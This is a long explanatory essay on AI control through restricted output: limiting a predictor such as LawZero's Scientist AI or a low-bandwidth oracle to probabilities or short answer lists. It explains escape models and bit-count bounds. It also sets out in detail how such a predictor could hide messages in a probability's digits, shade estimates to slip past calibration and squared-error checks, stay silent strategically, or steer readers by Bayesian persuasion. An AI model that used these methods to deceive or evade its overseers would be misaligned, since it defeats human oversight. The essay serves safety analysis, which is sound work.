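# Restricting an AI predictor to probabilities and short fixed answers

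## What is restricted, and why answers alone can do harm

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions about the world and takes no other action. It sends no emails, moves no money and runs no programs outside its own computer. For example, someone might ask it whether a drug will help patients with a certain lung disease, or whether a piece of software will open a security hole.

Older texts call such a system an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined the confinement problem as the challenge of keeping a superintelligent system in a closed environment while people still benefit from it.

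Some researchers would restrict the predictor further, letting it return only a probability or choose one answer from a list that people wrote and checked beforehand. The aim is to leave little room for steering, which means choosing an answer for its effect on what readers do instead of for its accuracy.

### How an answer acts through its reader

A predictor affects the world through the people and programs that act on its answers. A doctor who reads that a drug works may prescribe it, and an investor who reads that a company will fail may sell the shares. For that reason, even a system that only answers questions can count as an agent acting indirectly, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In their example, a predictor with no malice is rewarded in training for long-run accuracy. Answers that make the world more predictable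 raise its score, even if they harm people.

Free text gives an AI many more ways to do harm. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers whose side effects eventually lead to the system's release. A less obvious danger is dependence, where people may stop checking a machine because it is usually right. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists dependence alongside traps and social engineering.

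There is little evidence on how easily an oracle could persuade people to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and talked another, playing the supervisor, into opening the box surprisingly often. Because both players were human, the experiments are better evidence of supervisors' weakness than of machines' skill. Armstrong and O'Rourke also cite an existing example of weak manipulative oracles, news programs that feed users stories confirming what they already think.

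### The escape model

Because nobody knows how far answers could manipulate people, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case. In their model, the box is perfect, so the system can affect the world only through its answers. The system is also arbitrarily intelligent, and it receives the highest possible reward if it gets out and a strictly lower reward otherwise.

They describe this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a system that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. Theirs is about as small as such a process can be. After a person asks a question, the system picks one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Any of the ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ ends the episode. The output e eventually leads to release, and a system that maximises reward picks it.

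It makes no difference how rare e is. Suppose only one of a million possible outputs leads to release. A system that picked at random would hit it about once in a million tries, but a system that maximises reward would pick it the first time if it scores highest. Testing a sample of outputs is therefore poor reassurance, because the sample would probably miss the rare output that the maximiser would choose.

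There are two possible fixes in this model. Designers can remove e from the menu, which gives the low-bandwidth oracle, a predictor that can only choose from a short list of answers judged safe beforehand. Or they can remove the reward for choosing e, which gives the counterfactual oracle, a predictor that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke defend their pessimism by arguing that a design safe against the strongest system is also safe against weaker ones. That seems right for steering. But release is the only bad outcome in the model, so an honest mistake that tells a hospital a harmful drug is safe would count as an ordinary output. The model also assumes that e exists. This is hard to rule out for free text of any length, but much less plausible when the only outputs are yes and no.

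### Probability, Bayes' rule and the bit

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a statement is to be true. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 on many days should see rain on about seven in ten of them.

Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d),

where the bar means "given". Suppose one software package in a hundred contains a hidden back door, and a scanner flags 90% of those packages and 5% of the clean ones. The scanner flags a package. Of all packages, 0.9% are bad and flagged (0.01 × 0.9) and 4.95% are clean and flagged (0.99 × 0.05), so the chance that this one is bad is 0.9 / 5.85, or about 15%. The 1% from before the scan is the prior probability, and the 15% is the posterior probability.

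A bit is the information in one choice between two options, such as yes and no. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and a choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits.

### The Scientist AI plan

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a predictor of this kind, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI. The Canadian and German governments are backing LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

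The 2025 version of the system has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories, which are possible causal explanations of the data, and weighs them by Bayes' rule. A theory gets more weight if it makes the observed data likely and less if its description is long. Each extra bit of description halves the theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

The second part is an inference network, a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns only Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y given x. Ideally, Q(y | x) is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. If two theories are equally probable given the data, and one gives a drug a 0.9 chance of working and the other 0.3, the right output is 0.6. Nobody can run through every possible theory, so the network learns to approximate the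 average, largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add two components around the network. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the network to evaluate, and a scaffold of ordinary program code controls which answers are released. They also want to rewrite the training text so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source claimed it, leaving the network to estimate whether the claim is true. They give requirements for this rewriting but no finished algorithm. In March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, described the whole project as under way, with much still to do.

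### Three pillars of agency

LawZero's argument for such a narrow output starts with an account of what makes a system an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues say agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier that learns only to match its data is not, although it has a preference of sorts if its designers count errors on one class double. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

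In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that a system needs all three pillars of agency to pose the dangers of a runaway agent, so removing any one would prevent most of those risks. This follows from how they define agency. They still weaken two of the pillars, affordances and goal-directedness, because agency comes in degrees and a second safeguard helps if the first is incomplete. Anyone who doubts that goals can be kept out entirely therefore has reason to restrict affordances too.

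Limiting a predictor's output reduces its affordances, the actions available to it. A network that can return only a number cannot write a threatening letter or a malicious program, but the number can still do harm if people act on it. A bathroom scale poses little danger, but where officials fine every lorry above 40 tonnes, the scale's reading determines who is fined. LawZero intends its predictor to serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold, so an estimate that is slightly too low can let a harmful action through. A narrow output limits how much information an answer can contain, but the people who connect the answer to decisions determine how much depends on it.

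### Two purposes for one restriction

Designers restrict a predictor's answers for two reasons. Armstrong and O'Rourke want to contain a system that may already have goals. LawZero wants to train a system without goals and then leave it few ways to express any it develops anyway.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) explains how current systems acquire goals. Developers first train them to imitate human text, which people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some of this training rewards whatever human raters approve of, and raters can be flattered and deceived.

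Scientist AI's designers address this problem with consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of people using the predictor's answers. The network learns from a fixed body of data, and nobody selects one version over another because its forecasts had welcome effects. Bengio and colleagues propose to "train the AI within the box", whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed.

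Whether the system may have goals matters to anyone approving its list of answers. If it may, each permitted answer must be safe even when the system gives it falsely and at the worst moment. If training gave the system no goals, the remaining concern is error, and undirected errors are unlikely to combine into a plan.

Which case applies depends on how the model was trained. Letting a chatbot trained on human approval return only percentages restricts its output without changing its goals. LawZero's 2025 short-term plan also has this problem, because it would build a first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. The long-term plan would train from scratch, and the 2026 paper also rules out starting the predictor from a pre-trained language model.

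### Does a single correct answer remove all choice?

The 2025 plan makes a stronger claim than "few ways to express a goal". It holds that every question has one correct probability according to the world model, and that a network trained to the optimum can return only that probability. The network would then have no choice of output, and so no way to steer. The plan treats uniqueness as critical because, if several answers were equally correct, a hidden process could choose among them for their effects.

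They acknowledge the main caveat, which is that real training stops short of the optimum, so the network only approximates the correct probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct probability is 0.62 and the network is routinely off by up to 0.05. Any whole percentage from 57 to 67 would then pass for ordinary error. That leaves 11 possible answers, or about 3.5 bits per question, which is very little for a message but enough to move the answer across a threshold of 60% or 65%.

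Some questions have no unique answer. The conditional probability of y given x is the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of x. If x contradicts itself or the data, both probabilities are zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. The proposed remedy is to screen out inconsistent questions.

Other questions have several acceptable answers because publishing a forecast changes the event, and more than one forecast may come true once people have read it. In the 2026 design, the network estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold picks among the forecasts that would come true if announced, using criteria that people can audit. Somebody still has to make the choice, but it is now written in code that people can read. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such questions,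 also places the multiple answers in the scaffold rather than the network.

The 2026 safety argument also does not require a perfect network. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training produces a dangerous network by multiplying the largest share of dangerous networks among those with about the same training error by the factor by which training can raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and training raised it a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. They argue on structural grounds that both the share and the factor are small. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors, so it offers little assurance where one slightly wrong number could cause harm.

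### The decisions, in order

Whoever sets up such a predictor, or judges one that others have set up, has to decide:

1. Whether the predictor may already have goals. Where its training history is unclear, the escape model is the prudent assumption.
2. Which answers to permit, and how many bits they can carry.
3. How far a bare number could move the people who read it, and which programs will act on it unread.
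4. Whether releasing the answer will change the event it is about.
5. How to score the predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers.
6. How many questions to allow, given that short answers can add up to a long message.
7. How to get theories and explanations through, since neither fits into a number.

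## Fixing the permitted answers and counting what they can carry

Anyone who restricts a predictor has to write down every answer it may give. The shortest possible list is yes and no. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists yes-or-no answers among the controls researchers had already proposed for oracles, along with resetting the system after each question so that it cannot manipulate a user gradually. Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the idea of short answers into a complete design, the low-bandwidth oracle.

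### The list and the reward

People give the predictor a list L of permitted answers, where |L| is the number of answers. In the escape model, the predictor picks the listed answer that gets the highest reward, so the design's safety depends on how well people vet each answer.

The list also does part of the work of asking the question. Suppose L is a list of companies, and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the reward

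R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the rank, at the end of the week, of the company the predictor named. With five companies, naming the best one earns (5 − 1) / 4 = 1, naming the second earns 0.75, and naming the worst earns 0. The formula counts places and ignores money, so naming the winner earns 1 whether it won by a hair or doubled in value.

People do not need to put the question into words. A sufficiently intelligent predictor could work out what they want, so they could use it for goals they recognise but cannot define. The drawback is that anyone who later judges the set-up has no written question to compare the answers with.

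Some answers are hard to score even afterwards. If the predictor recommends a research project and people fund it, they have nothing to compare it with. The proposed remedy is to also fund a project chosen at random and reward the predictor if its choice does better. In *Contest* (2019), a public call for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong applied this to a choice among a million AI safety projects, with a year to judge the result. He acknowledged that restricting the predictor's answers prevents people from asking whatever they like or holding long discussions to clarify terms.

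According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the prizes for low-bandwidth questions went to Wei_Dai, for a question about predicting crime, and William_S, for one about criticising plans. In William_S's scheme, people list lines of criticism of a plan. The predictor picks one, people pick another at random, and they think about both before judging which was more useful.

All these schemes reward the predictor for what happens after people have read its answer and acted on it. LawZero's consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of reward. The low-bandwidth oracle uses it, which gives the predictor an incentive to pick an answer that will come true because people heard it, and leaves the list of permitted answers as the main protection.

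The other protection is an episodic reward, which the predictor earns for one answer without gaining anything from later ones. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together do damage. Under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, a commenter objected that the episodic assumption amounts to assuming the AI will play nice. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward, so they can define it as episodic and train the system that way. His reply covers what designers choose to reward, but a trained network may still end up with aims they never rewarded, which is one reason to keep the list of permitted answers short as well.

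### How long is the shortest dangerous message?

If people want more general answers than a hand-written list allows, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only messages shorter than K. They offer no method for estimating it. When they need a figure, they suppose people are confident that messages of up to 5 bits, or 32 different messages, are safe. Under that assumption, a yes-or-no answer would be allowed, but a whole-number percentage, which takes 6.7 bits, would be too long.

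Experiments can only lower the estimate of K. If somebody finds a harmful message of 40 bits, K is at most 40. If a thousand people try to write a harmful 40-bit message and fail, K could still be 12, because a more capable system might find a harmful message that they missed.

The alternative is to read every possible message. At a minute each, a reviewer needs about half an hour for the 32 messages of 5 bits and 27 working weeks for the 65,536 messages of 16 bits. Reading every 40-bit message, the size a computer normally uses to store a five-letter word, would take two million years of nonstop work. Past about 20 bits, people can no longer vet the messages one by one and have to rely on general arguments about what such messages could do.

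An answer's length also doesn't measure what the question contributes. "Yes" carries one bit, but in reply to "Should we build the machine described in this 400-page plan?" it approves all 400 pages. If the people asking wrote the plan, they at least know what is in it, but if another AI wrote it, a one-bit answer can lead people to act on a long message that nobody counted. Reviewers therefore have to vet each answer together with its question, and they should know who wrote the question.

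### Counting the answers

A choice among m answers carries at most log₂ m bits, so the task is to find m. The next few paragraphs derive the bound used in the last column of this table.

| Permitted answers | Number of answers | Bits | Bound on harm if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Whole percentages, 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 0.0001 |
| A 16-bit probability | 65,536 | 16 | 0.066 |
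| One project out of a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 (no protection) |
| A page of prose | astronomically many | thousands | no protection |

A page of prose holds about 3,000 characters. Readers can guess most letters from the ones before, but even if each character carries only one bit, the page carries roughly 3,000 bits.

The count has to include everything about the answer that can vary. If the predictor may write 0.5, 0.50 or .5, it has three ways to give the same number. If it can reply after two seconds or after nine, the delay can carry information too. A scaffold can remove both channels by printing every answer in one format after a fixed wait.

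Who receives the bits also matters. One contestant proposed that an oracle guess the forgotten passwords of bitcoin wallets, with a program copying each guess straight into the wallet so that no person reads it. The guess may carry a hundred bits, but people learn only whether the wallet opened. Counting only that one bit is reasonable if the program only tests the guess. If the program could run the text as a command, all hundred bits would count.

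### The bound m × p

Suppose each of m permitted answers has a probability of at most p of causing a given harm if the predictor gives it, where p reflects the reviewers' remaining doubt about an answer after vetting. A predictor that selected answers to cause the harm would search the list for one that works, so the relevant risk is the probability that the list contains at least one such answer.

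The chance that at least one of several things is true never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

P(at least one of the m answers would set off the harm) ≤ p + p + … + p = m × p.

If p is one in a million, the bound is 0.000002 for yes and no, 0.0001 for whole percentages and 0.066 for a 16-bit probability. It holds whether or not the entries are independent. Since b bits allow 2ᵇ answers, each extra bit doubles the bound. With p still at one in a million, someone who accepts a total risk of one in a thousand can permit 1,000 answers, or just under 10 bits.

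Armstrong's list of a million projects fails this test because, at one in a million per entry, the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. The size of the list therefore doesn't make it safe, but it could still be safe because people wrote the proposals and can check the winning one before they fund it.

The weak point is p, which is a judgement. No experiment can establish a chance of one in a million for a system more capable than any that people have tested. Reviewers may also be wrong about every entry at once, for instance if they overlook a trading program that reads the output. Such errors matter much less when the list is short. If the true p is one in a thousand, the bound rises to 0.002 for yes and no and to 0.1 for whole percentages, and it is worthless for 16-bit probabilities.

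### Answers that are dangerous by their meaning

The bound fails when an answer is dangerous because of what it means. Suppose an operator asks whether a reactor is safe to restart, and the permitted answers are yes and no. The reactor is not safe, but the predictor returns "yes" and the operator restarts it. The probability that this answer sets off a disaster is close to 1, so the sum over the two answers gives no protection. Shortening the list cannot help, because a question needs at least two possible answers.

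The escape model omits this danger, although *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already acknowledged that an oracle's answers might themselves be dangerous. The remedy is to change the question so that a false answer does little damage. The operator could keep the reactor shut down and ask which of twelve components the engineers should inspect first. The worst answer would then waste one inspection. William_S's question about plans is similarly low-risk, because a bad choice wastes only some thinking time.

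Letting a predictor choose among actions can be dangerous even when people wrote every option. In the discussion under *Contest*, a commenter called cousin_it imagined that a hostile AI is about to arise and that one of the offered actions would stop it. The predictor might recommend a different action, under which the hostile AI wins and gives the predictor its maximum reward. The harm comes from the predictor not recommending the action that would stop the hostile AI, so no option on the list need look suspicious.

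For each question, reviewers can ask whether they could accept the consequences if the predictor gave the worst answer on the list at the worst possible time. If they could not, they need either an independent check before anyone acts on the answer or a different question.

### A number or "noprediction"

Bengio and colleagues formally define the permitted answers of their 2026 predictor. The designers choose B, the number of binary digits. The released answer is either a multiple of 1/2ᴮ strictly between 0 and 1, or the symbol "noprediction". If B is 16, there are 65,535 such numbers, and "noprediction" brings the total to 65,536 answers, or exactly 16 bits. The definition works for any B, and they do not recommend a value.

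Only the scaffold can return "noprediction", which it substitutes for the network's number when releasing that number looks too risky. Designers first name a harmful event H. The scaffold then gets two probabilities of H from the network, one assuming the number is released and one assuming nothing is. It withholds the number if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by a set threshold α or more. For example, if releasing a number raises the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the release.

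Readers can learn something even when the scaffold withholds an estimate. Suppose somebody asks whether a certain recipe would produce a poison gas. The scaffold prints an estimate of 2%, because releasing it does no harm, but replaces an estimate of 95% with "noprediction", because releasing it would help a poisoner. Anyone who knows this rule can conclude from "noprediction" that the recipe probably works, so "noprediction" needs vetting like every other permitted answer.

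The rule has another weakness here, because it measures only how much more harm releasing an answer would do than withholding it. If the network predicts that silence will reveal the recipe, its estimate of H under silence rises, the difference shrinks, and the scaffold may release the 95% after all. Bengio and colleagues say the rule assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and has no downstream effects. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk.

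A scaffold could refuse questions such as the poison recipe based on the question alone, before the network has computed an answer. If it refuses every question about making poisons, a reader can't learn from "noprediction" whether a given recipe works. But doctors and safety inspectors then can't get harmless answers on the same subject.

A question about a patient's dose is different, because the nurse must decide what dose to give, if any, even when the predictor doesn't answer. For such questions, the designers need to write down in advance what people will do when the answer is "noprediction", and then vet that action.

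### Room to hide in an accurate-looking number

A predictor can use a probability to send a message and still look accurate. Suppose that errors within a band one percentage point wide go unnoticed. A 16-bit output has 65,536 possible values between 0 and 1, so about 655 of them fall inside the band. The predictor could send about 9.4 bits by choosing among them, which is more than half of the output's 16 bits.

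Rounding to whole percentages removes nearly all of this room. If the true estimate is near the middle of a step, every value in the band rounds to the same number, so the predictor has no choice. If it is near a boundary, such as the one between 62 and 63, the predictor can choose either number, which carries one bit.

In general, the hidden room is about B + log₂ w bits, where w is the width of the band as a fraction of 1. For a one-point band, log₂ w is about −6.6. Once B passes about 7, each extra binary digit adds a full bit to the hidden room and no checkable information. At 32 binary digits, the hidden room is more than 25 bits.

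A one-point band is also optimistic, because a reviewer needs about 10,000 forecasts near 50% with known outcomes to detect that they are consistently one point too high. With 100 outcomes, the reviewer can detect only an error of about ten points. A predictor that hides a message in the last digits can also shift some answers up and others down, so that its average error is zero and calibration checks find nothing. If the band is ten points wide, even whole percentages leave the predictor several values to choose among, and a reviewer who wants to prevent this must round to the nearest 10%.

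Information hidden in a probability's last digits does harm only if something can decode it. A person who sees 0.6237 is unlikely to decode anything from the 37, but another program might, as might the network itself if a later question contains the earlier answer. Rounding the number before it leaves the scaffold prevents both, provided the scaffold stores the rounded version and deletes the original.

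### Rounding and rare harms

Rounding everyday forecasts to whole percentages barely affects their accuracy. It changes each forecast by at most half a percentage point, which adds at most 0.000025 to its expected squared error. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, ten thousand times as much.

Rounding can hide large differences in the risk of rare harms. Suppose a predictor screens a million actions by another AI. People should expect 1,000 accidents if each action has a 0.1% chance of causing one, but only 10 if the chance is 0.001%. Rounded to whole percentages, both estimates become 0%, so the scaffold would treat them alike.

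Adding binary digits is a poor remedy because the steps between permitted answers stay evenly spaced. The smallest number in the 16-bit output set is 1/65,536, or about 0.0015%, so even 16 bits cannot express 0.001%. Yet the same set has hundreds of steps between 50% and 51%, far more than anyone needs, and a predictor could use them to hide a message.

A better list spaces its answers unevenly. For example, designers might permit 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 97%, 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999%. With "noprediction", that makes 16 answers, or 4 bits, and a bound of 0.000016 if p is one in a million. This list separates the two accident rates and carries fewer bits than whole percentages. It would suit a guardrail, where the main use is telling small risks apart. It would be too coarse for a weather service, because rounding would move a forecast of 37% by 12 or 13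 points.

A predictor can still misreport very low probabilities, because rare events are hard to check. Reviewers who want to be 95% sure that a risk is below 0.1% need about 3,000 cases without an accident. For a risk below 0.001%, they need about 300,000. A predictor could therefore report 0.01% when its own estimate is 0.1%, and go unnoticed for a long time. That difference is enough to get a harmful action past a threshold of 0.05%. For actions of this kind, the designers should set the threshold at least ten times lower than they otherwise would.

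Another way to save bits is to ask only about the threshold. If a guardrail blocks an action whenever the risk exceeds 0.01%, people can ask whether the probability is above 0.01% and permit only yes, no and unknown, which carry at most about 1.6 bits. Bengio and colleagues define a similar system that answers true when the probability is close enough to 1, false when it is close enough to 0, and unknown in between. They also argue that such interval questions have definite answers given the data, even when the event itself is uncertain, and that designers can allow for the network's errors by adding a safety margin. This approach is less flexible, because people have to ask again if they change the threshold, and every extra question adds to the bits the answers can carry.

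### Signs of a badly drawn list

Someone judging a system that others have set up can look for these faults:

- The list has a free-text entry, such as "other (please specify)". One such field can carry thousands of bits, whatever the rest of the list looks like.
- The predictor, or another AI, wrote the options. The bit count then covers only the choice among them, and misses whatever their author put into the wording.
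- Reviewers approved the answers without the questions. "Yes" and "no" pass any such review, including the one for the reactor.
- The steps are finer than anyone can check. Four decimal places on a forecast that people can verify only to within five points leave a wide choice of numbers that look equally good.
- The steps are too coarse where the decision falls. If a program blocks actions above 0.05% and the lowest answers are 0% and 1%, rounding makes the decision.
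- There is no way to decline, or "noprediction" appears only when the answer would have been alarming.
- Nobody can state m. This usually means that the list has grown since the review, or that timing and formatting were never part of the count.

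## How far a single number can move the person who reads it

As the reactor example showed, the m × p bound gives no protection when people act on what an answer means, so it doesn't limit how much a short answer can influence its reader. Economists have worked out how much a sender can influence a reader who reasons perfectly, and other researchers have measured how much AI systems' answers influence ordinary people.

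### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether a sender can gain by choosing what a reader learns, even when the reader knows the sender's aim and applies Bayes' rule correctly. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but by law he must report the result honestly.

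Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge gives each defendant a probability of guilt of 0.3 and acquits all 100. If his investigation always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. He gets the most convictions from a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that 30 of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so she gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and convicts all 60, twice as many as when she learns the truth.

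A predictor that knows who is guilty could do the same with numbers, by reporting 0.5 for 60 defendants and 0 for the other 40. These reports are perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the defendants given 0.5 are guilty and none of those given 0 are. The judge may know exactly how the predictor picks its numbers, and she still has no better choice than to convict, although half the people she convicts are innocent. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent. If she needs slightly more, the predictor can incriminate 29 innocent defendants instead of 30.)

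Calibration leaves the predictor only one constraint, which is that its reports must average out to the base rate. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Let p be the base rate and T the probability at which readers act. If the predictor reports T or more in a share s of cases, its average report is at least s × T, so

s ≤ p / T.

With p = 0.3 and T = 0.5, the ceiling is 60%, and the prosecutor reaches it.

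The same formula applies to a guardrail. Suppose that 0.1% of another AI's actions are harmful and that a program blocks any action with an estimated risk of 1% or more. A calibrated predictor could make the program block up to 0.1 / 1 = 10% of all actions, a hundred times as many as are harmful. It could even more easily let every harmful action through by reporting 0.1% for every action. These reports are calibrated, because one action in a thousand is harmful, but they are all below the threshold, so the program blocks nothing. Anyone who judged this guardrail by its calibration alone would approve it.

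### What a squared-error score catches

Squared error is a stricter test than calibration. The scorer squares the difference between each reported probability and the outcome (1 if guilty, 0 if not), then averages the squares over all cases. Lower is better. In the courtroom example, 60 of the 100 reports are off by 0.5 and the other 40 are exactly right, so the average is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

| Reports | Calibrated | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Squared error |
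|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for 60 people, 0 for 40 | yes | 60 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 1 for the guilty, 0 for the innocent | yes | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.15 is evidence of steering only if the reader knows the predictor could have scored 0. An honest predictor relying on a poor forensic test, one that wrongly flags three in seven innocent people, would report the same numbers and get the same score. An outside reviewer who saw only the reports couldn't tell the two predictors apart. Training makes the comparison automatically, because a network gets a better score by using all its information than by withholding some. The score therefore works better for training a predictor than for auditing one that somebody else trained.

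For rare harms, the difference in score is also small. The guardrail that always reports 0.1% has a squared error of about 0.001, and a perfect one scores 0. A reviewer could easily overlook that gap, though it represents 1,000 accidents in a million actions.

A predictor can also steer by shading estimates that are already close to the threshold. Squared error strongly discourages large shifts but barely discourages small ones. If the predictor's true estimate is p and it reports q, its expected squared error rises by (q − p)², so reporting 0.50 instead of 0.48 for a defendant adds only 0.0004. This shading breaks calibration, but a reviewer would need thousands of outcomes to notice.

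### Readers who respond in proportion

The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that he can benefit only if her action is not a linear function of her belief.

Suppose an inspector has to check 100 factories, 30 of which break the rules, and spends ten hours times the reported probability on each. If the predictor reports 1 for the 30 offenders and 0 for the rest, she spends ten hours at each offender, or 300 hours in all. If it reports 0.5 for 60 factories that include all the offenders, and 0 for the rest, she spends five hours at each of the 60, which is also 300. If it reports 0.3 for all 100, she spends three hours at each, again 300. A calibrated predictor can't change her total hours, but it can shift them from guilty factories to innocent ones, which is a reason to check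 the squared error as well.

An AI predictor has less room to steer people who adjust their response gradually as the probability changes than people who act only when it passes a cut-off. But many decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, don't allow a gradual response.

### One bit is enough for a yes-or-no decision

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can achieve as much by recommending an action as he can with any other kind of report. Suppose the prosecutor has fifty different reports that each lead to a conviction. He can replace them all with the word "convict". The probability of guilt given that word is an average of the fifty original probabilities, each at least 0.5, so it is also at least 0.5 and the judge convicts just as often.

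For a yes-or-no decision, one bit therefore gives the sender all the influence he can have over a reader who reasons correctly. The prosecutor would win no more convictions with a percentage or a page of prose. Cutting a predictor's output from a page to a number, or from a number to a yes or no, does not reduce this kind of steering.

Narrowing the output still protects readers who reason badly, because it leaves no room for flattery or threats. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, including those that let him lie. But this result applies only to readers who share the sender's prior, know how he chooses his reports and update correctly, so how much narrowing helps depends on how far real people differ from such readers.

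### Fewer answers than choices

Shortening the list of allowed answers starts to reduce the predictor's influence when the list has fewer answers than the reader has possible actions. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies senders who can use only a fixed number of messages, such as a loan officer who must assign a borrower one of a bank's rating grades.

In an example of the kind they analyse, a committee will fund one of five projects, or none. Exactly one will work, and each is equally likely to be that one. The committee funds a project only if it thinks the project has at least a 50% chance of working. The adviser knows which one will work, but wants the committee to fund a project and doesn't care which.

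With two permitted answers, "project A" and "none", the adviser says "project A" in the 20% of cases where A works and in another 20% of all cases, where it doesn't. Half of these recommendations are right, so the committee follows them and funds a project 40% of the time. With three answers, "A", "B" and "C", he names the right project if it is one of the three and otherwise picks one of them at random. Each recommendation is right 60% of the time, so the committee always funds something, and a fourth answer would not increase his influence.

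Aybas and Turkel prove that giving a sender with k messages one more raises his payoff, measured from his worst outcome, by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can raise it by at most 200%, an eleventh by 22%, and a hundred-and-first by about 2%. Once there are as many messages as the reader has actions, or as the world has relevant states, further messages add nothing.

Slightly shortening a long list of allowed answers barely reduces how much the predictor can steer its reader, and only cuts to a handful of answers could matter. If an operator can approve, refuse or call a supervisor, three answers already give the predictor full influence over her decision. Moving from 101 percentages to 16 levels doesn't reduce that influence, though it does leave less room for hidden messages.

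*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) shows that in some settings a sender loses a great deal when he has few messages. It also proves that even approximating the sender's best scheme is computationally hard in general. That is weak reassurance, because the hardness concerns large problems, and anyone can solve a case with three answers and five projects by hand.

### One answer for several decisions

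A sender with too few messages can regain much of his influence by using each message to cover several decisions. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives the example of a firm that wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. With one message per project, the firm can get 0.5 / 0.875 = 4/7 of its projects approved, or 57%.

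Now suppose the firm has only half as many messages as projects, and each message is either "good" or "bad". If it uses them on half the projects and says nothing about the rest, investors approve 2/7 of all projects, or 29%. It does better by sending one message for each pair of projects. It says "good" whenever both are good, and one time in six when only one is. The probability of a "good" message is then 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and after that message each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good. Investors then approve both, so they approve 33% of projects overall.

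As the bundles grow, the share that investors approve approaches 52%. The firm thus gets about 91% of the influence with half the messages. It also gets more approvals than it would under full honesty, when investors would approve only the good half.

Bundling works because a single answer depends on several projects at once. A predictor that receives each question separately and keeps no memory can't bundle projects like this. But it could if someone asked it whether a batch of fifty software updates is safe, even if it could only answer yes or no.

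### A bare verdict against a verdict with reasons

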